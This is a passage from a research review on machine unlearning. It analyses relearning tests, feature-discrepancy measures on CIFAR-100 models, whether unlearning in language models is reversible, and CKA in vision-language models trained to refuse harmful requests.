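$$\sum_i \frac{\lVert F^{+}_{r,i} - F^{+}_{u,i}\rVert_F^2}{\eta^2 \lVert g_i\rVert^2} = \lVert \Phi_r\Phi_r^{\top} - \Phi_u\Phi_u^{\top}\rVert_F^2$$

The subscripts $r$ and $u$ stand for the retrained and unlearned models. $F^{+}_{r,i}$ contains the retrained model's outputs on every input after one step on example $i$. The step size is $\eta$, $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output for that example, and the rows of $\Phi$ are the representations. The right-hand side is zero only if the two models have the same table of dot products.

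CKA compares tables of dot products between representations, but it subtracts the averages first and ignores overall scale. Doubling every representation and halving the head's weights therefore leaves both CKA and the outputs unchanged. But it makes the dot products four times as large, so the same training step has four times the effect. Two models with a CKA of 1 can still behave differently under further training.

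The proposition covers one training step on the head and assumes the two models start with exactly equal outputs. It also gives only a total, so a particular step may show no difference between the models. If both models classify an example correctly and with confidence, $g_i$ is close to zero and the step changes very little. Both models get forget images wrong, so $g_i$ is usually large on them, which makes relearning a good way to expose a difference.

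In the same example, the third number could be a mark that the unlearning method added to every airplane, unrelated to what the original model knew, and the model would still relearn the class faster. Rapid relearning therefore shows that the model differs from a retrained one in a way that helps it learn the class, but the cause may not be leftover knowledge.

### When forgetting requires learning

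People often think of unlearning as subtraction. Dolgova and colleagues construct a case in which a model must learn something new to match retraining.

Each example has a positive or negative label and three numbers. The first number is a shortcut, because its sign always matches the label. The product of the other two is a second signal, whose sign matches the label on the retain set and is reversed on the forget set. Suppose the forget set is 1% of the data. In the retain set, the last two numbers are each 0.1 or −0.1, so their product has size 0.01. In the forget set, the product has size 0.99. Weighted by their shares of the data, the retain and forget sets contribute $0.99 \times 0.01$ and $0.01 \times 0.99$ in opposite directions, so they cancel.

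A small network trained on all the data learns only the shortcut. Once the forget set is removed, the product predicts every label correctly. The part of the network that computes the product trains faster as its weights grow, while the part that computes the shortcut does not. By Theorem 4.1, if the model is retrained for long enough, the shortcut becomes negligible relative to the product feature, which the original model never had. This happens however small the forget set is.

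Random relabelling that starts from the original model does not reach the solution that retraining reaches, even with extra training on the retain set. With or without that extra training, the ratio of the shortcut's strength to the product feature's tends to $(1-\varepsilon)/2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the forget set's share of the data. If that share is 1%, the shortcut stays about 50 times as strong as the product feature, whereas retraining brings the ratio to zero. Gradient ascent reaches the same balance as retraining, but can take almost as long.

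The data are artificial, with a cancellation chosen to make the point, so the theorem shows what can happen but not how often. It does show that tests which only check for traces of the forgotten concept cannot detect when a model lacks something retraining would have taught it.

### Measuring missing features

Dolgova and colleagues look for missing features in real networks by comparing groups of 20 models trained with different random seeds. They run every model on the same inputs, apply PCA to its representations and record how strongly each input activates each leading component. They then cluster components from different models that have similar activation patterns, and count each cluster as one feature. A feature's strength $w_t$ is the average variance of the components in its cluster.

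For each feature $t$ of a reference group $R$, they find the most similar component in any model of another group $M$. If the correlation is $\rho_t$, the penalty and the overall discrepancy are

$$d_t = \sqrt{1 - \min(1,\, \rho_t/\gamma)^2}, \qquad D(R, M) = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_t (w_t d_t)^2}{\sum_t w_t^2}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the correlation that counts as a full match. Suppose the retrained models have two features, with strengths 4 and 3, and $\gamma = 0.8$. The unlearned models match the first fully but reach a correlation of only 0.48 on the second. The penalties are 0 and $\sqrt{1 - 0.6^2} = 0.8$, so the discrepancy is $2.4/5 = 0.48$. If the stronger feature were the poorly matched one, it would be 0.64.

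Unlike CKA, this measure depends on which group of models is the reference. With the retrained models as the reference, it counts features that the unlearned models lack, and swapping the groups counts features that the unlearned models have but the retrained ones don't. The measure is lenient, though, because a feature needs only one good match in any of the 20 models, and a fully matched feature can have the wrong strength without penalty.

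In the main experiment, three researchers removed 20 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes from ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer. Retraining removed some of the original model's features and added others in roughly equal amounts. The researchers then froze each model, trained a new linear head to recognise 102 kinds of flower, and computed the discrepancy on the flower images. Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would change without the forget data. AMUN trains on slightly altered forget images with wrong labels, and LTD is an earlier method by two of the three researchers.

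| Model | Missing retraining features | Flower accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 forget accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.000 | 90.3 | 0.0 |
| Original | 0.049 | 89.7 | about 100 |
| Influence unlearning | 0.050 | 89.7 | 100.0 |
| Representation unlearning | 0.079 | 85.6 | 2.8 |
| LTD | 0.099 | 85.5 | 0.0 |
| SalUn | 0.134 | 80.4 | 0.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.139 | 79.6 | 0.3 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.144 | 84.4 | 0.0 |
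| AMUN | 0.151 | 78.0 | 2.1 |
| Random relabelling | 0.160 | 75.5 | 0.4 |

The discrepancy predicts flower accuracy well, with a rank correlation of about −0.93 across the eight unlearning methods. NegGrad+ is the main exception. LTD and NegGrad+ have the same forget accuracy as retraining but transfer less well, so output measures would not have revealed this difference.

The original model, which has forgotten nothing, has a lower discrepancy than any unlearned model. The model produced by influence unlearning has the next lowest, and it still recognises every forget image. A low score therefore shows only that a model still has the features a retrained model would use on pictures of flowers, not whether it has forgotten the classes.

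The original model has nearly all of those features too, so the seven methods that removed the classes must have lost features that the original model had and retraining would have kept. In this experiment, the measure mainly predicts collateral damage. Discrepancy from the original model might predict flower accuracy just as well, and reporting both discrepancies would show whether the comparison with retraining improves the prediction.

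In a second experiment, on the forgotten classes themselves, Dolgova and colleagues trained a new head on the retain set plus half of the forget images, then measured how far its accuracy on all the forget images differed from a retrained model's. They compared this gap with a two-sided discrepancy, which counts both missing and extra features. The original model and influence unlearning formed a separate group. Among the other seven methods, larger discrepancies were associated with larger gaps. Representation unlearning came closest to retraining on the standard accuracy measures, but it had the largest discrepancy on the forget images and one of the largest gaps after relearning.

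Training a new head on the retain set alone would have hidden all this. After influence unlearning, such a head scores 100.0% on retained training images, 0.0% on forget images and 70.3% on the test set, almost the same as the 100.0%, 0.0% and 70.8% for a retrained model. A head trained without any examples of a class would be expected to score zero on it, so the 0.0% on forget images isn't evidence that unlearning worked.

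The results were broadly similar with a ResNet-56 and with a much smaller forget set of images with blue or green borders. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, most unlearned models stayed so close to the original that Dolgova and colleagues avoid ranking them.

### Putting the missing features back

Dolgova and colleagues changed the features directly to test whether missing features cause the loss of accuracy, because a correlation across eight methods that differ in many other ways cannot show this. They paired each unlearned model with a retrained model from the same seed, computed how the retrained model's features that the unlearned model lacked responded to each image, and added those responses to the unlearned model's representation. They added the responses in four stages, from about a quarter of the measured discrepancy to all of it, and trained a new head at each stage.

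With SalUn, adding the features recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers and on recognising cat and dog breeds, while adding the same number of random responses did not. The same was true for LTD, AMUN and NegGrad+.

The random control is weaker than it looks because it gives the linear head no new information. Each random response is a weighted sum of the unlearned model's own activations, which the head can already compute. The real intervention gives the head access to part of a network that scores 90% on flowers. The experiment therefore shows that the missing features are useful, but not that they are specifically what retraining contributes. To test that, a control could add features of the original model that the unlearned model has lost. If those features worked equally well, the explanation would again be collateral damage.

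For relearning, the intervention also removed features that the unlearned model had and the retrained one lacked. This brought SalUn's accuracy on forget images much closer to the retrained model's, including on forget images not used to design the intervention. A control with the same removals but random additions also helped SalUn, though less, so the extra features explain part of the gap. With AMUN, the full intervention moved accuracy closer to the retrained model's, while the control moved it further away.

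Some of this convergence is inevitable, since replacing enough of one model's features with another's must make the two behave alike. The AMUN result is more informative because it depended on which features replaced the old ones. It is the best evidence in these experiments that the measure identifies features that affect relearning.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting in language models

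In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) asked whether internal measurements can predict whether relearning will restore a language model's performance. They call forgetting reversible if brief fine-tuning brings accuracy on the forget set close to its original level, and catastrophic if accuracy on the retain set collapses as well. Ideal unlearning would be irreversible but not catastrophic.

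They used CKA, Fisher information and two measures based on PCA to compare the original model with the unlearned model and with the relearned one. PCA similarity is the cosine between the two models' first principal components at a layer. PCA shift is the movement of the average activation in the plane of the original model's first two components.

The mean PCA distance is the length of the PCA shift, averaged over layers. For a model with two layers whose averages move by $(3, 4)$ and $(0, 1)$, the lengths are 5 and 1, so the mean distance is 3.

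After a single round of unlearning on Yi-6B, a language model with 6 billion parameters, PCA similarity and CKA stayed close to 1 at every layer, and relearning restored most of the lost accuracy. Another test used gradient ascent for 100 successive requests to remove scientific abstracts and computer code. The table shows values before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning on the forget set. The distances are zero before unlearning by definition.

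| Learning rate | Forget accuracy (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | Mean PCA distance on forget texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 78.9 → 16.8 → 80.8 | 65.5 → 14.4 → 65.2 | 0 → 9.6 → 2.1 |
| $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 78.9 → 9.1 → 80.0 | 65.5 → 6.2 → 65.0 | 0 → 11.5 → 1.4 |
| $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 78.9 → 0.0 → 2.1 | 65.5 → 0.0 → 1.8 | 0 → 133 → 105 |

Accuracy collapsed at all three learning rates, but relearning restored it at only the two lower ones. Retain accuracy recovered even though relearning used only forget texts, so the model must still have had most of its ability on the retain texts. The return of forget accuracy is weaker evidence that ability survived unlearning, since training on the forget set would also teach those texts to a model that had never seen them. Putting a retrained model through the same relearning would show how much of the recovery was new learning.

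The mean PCA distance separated the recoverable gradient-ascent models from the unrecoverable one before relearning began, with 95% confidence intervals that do not overlap. Output accuracy alone would not have predicted which models recover. Random relabelling at the middle learning rate cut forget accuracy to 0.1%, but relearning brought it back to 80.8%. Gradient ascent at the highest learning rate cut it to zero, and it stayed near zero after relearning.

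But the learning rate separates the models equally well. A higher rate changes the weights more, which moves the activations further and makes the damage harder to repair. The distance on retain texts was just as extreme, at 121 after unlearning, so the measure detected a broken model rather than the removal of particular knowledge. The distances at the two lower rates overlap too much to rank the models.

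PCA similarity and shift also use only the one or two directions of greatest variance. This study also tested Qwen2.5-7B, which has massive activations. In such a model, a similarity near 1 may mean only that the dominant direction barely changed.

The boundary between the categories is vague. Xu and colleagues cite negative preference optimisation, run with six requests at the highest learning rate, as an example of mild, reversible forgetting. But its forget accuracy fell from 78.9% to 71.6% after unlearning and was 71.2% after relearning, so relearning did not reverse the loss. They acknowledge that precise thresholds are hard to set.

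They also report one case that seems close to the ideal. It combined gradient ascent, ordinary training on retain data and WAGLE, a method that updates only the weights with the most influence on forgetting. Relearning did not undo the large PCA distances on the forget texts, and damage to the retain set was modest. However, relearning here used only retain texts or unrelated ones, whereas in the main experiments, relearning on as little as 10% of the forget set restored performance. Unlearning can therefore be called irreversible only relative to a particular relearning test, since a stronger test could restore performance.

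### A large change in behaviour with a high CKA

Vision-language models accept both images and text, so a model can be trained to unlearn with one and be tested with the other. In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained three of these models to refuse harmful requests, using only text or only images. They then measured how often harmful requests in the other form still succeeded, and used CKA to compare each model's activations before and after training.

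In five of the six combinations of model and training form, lower CKA on the untrained form went with better transfer of refusals. The exception was text-only unlearning in LLaVA, a model that converts image features into vectors its language model can process. The success rate of harmful image requests fell from 86% to 1%, but CKA on harmful images was still 0.95.

Balaji and colleagues conclude that the change happened at a decision boundary near the output and that the internal representations didn't shift. CKA can't establish this, because it would miss a shift shared by all the harmful images. Comparing the average activation before and after unlearning would test for such a shift. Either way, a developer who took the high CKA to mean that nothing had changed would have been badly wrong about the model's behavior.

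### Correlation and intervention

A measure can help predict an outcome without capturing its cause. If large PCA distances reliably accompany damage that relearning can't repair, a developer can use them as a warning. But the evidence for this comes from a few methods and settings, and the rule may fail on a method that works differently. Amnesiac didn't fit the pattern among the CIFAR-10 models, nor did LLaVA among the vision-language models.

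Correlations become even less reliable when a method optimises the measure directly. RMU, for example, rewards a large shift, so it could score a high PCA distance without making the knowledge harder to recover.

Interventions avoid some of these problems, but they answer narrower questions. In their experiment with biology, Wybitul and colleagues studied the side effects of unlearning. Xiang and colleagues subtracted an activation shift to test whether knowledge survived unlearning. Rupa and Andy removed a probe's direction, and their result suggests that a good indicator of memorised text may contribute little to the model's ability to produce that text.

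The same approach could test the link between representations and relearning. A researcher could take one unlearned classifier and add a vector that the head ignores to every forget representation. The outputs and the forget-set CKA would stay the same, and the vector would add no knowledge about the class. The argument behind Proposition 3.1 implies that the model should still relearn the class faster when only the head is trained. If it did, relearning speed would partly measure how distinctly a model represents the forget inputs, and comparisons between unlearning methods would need to control for that.
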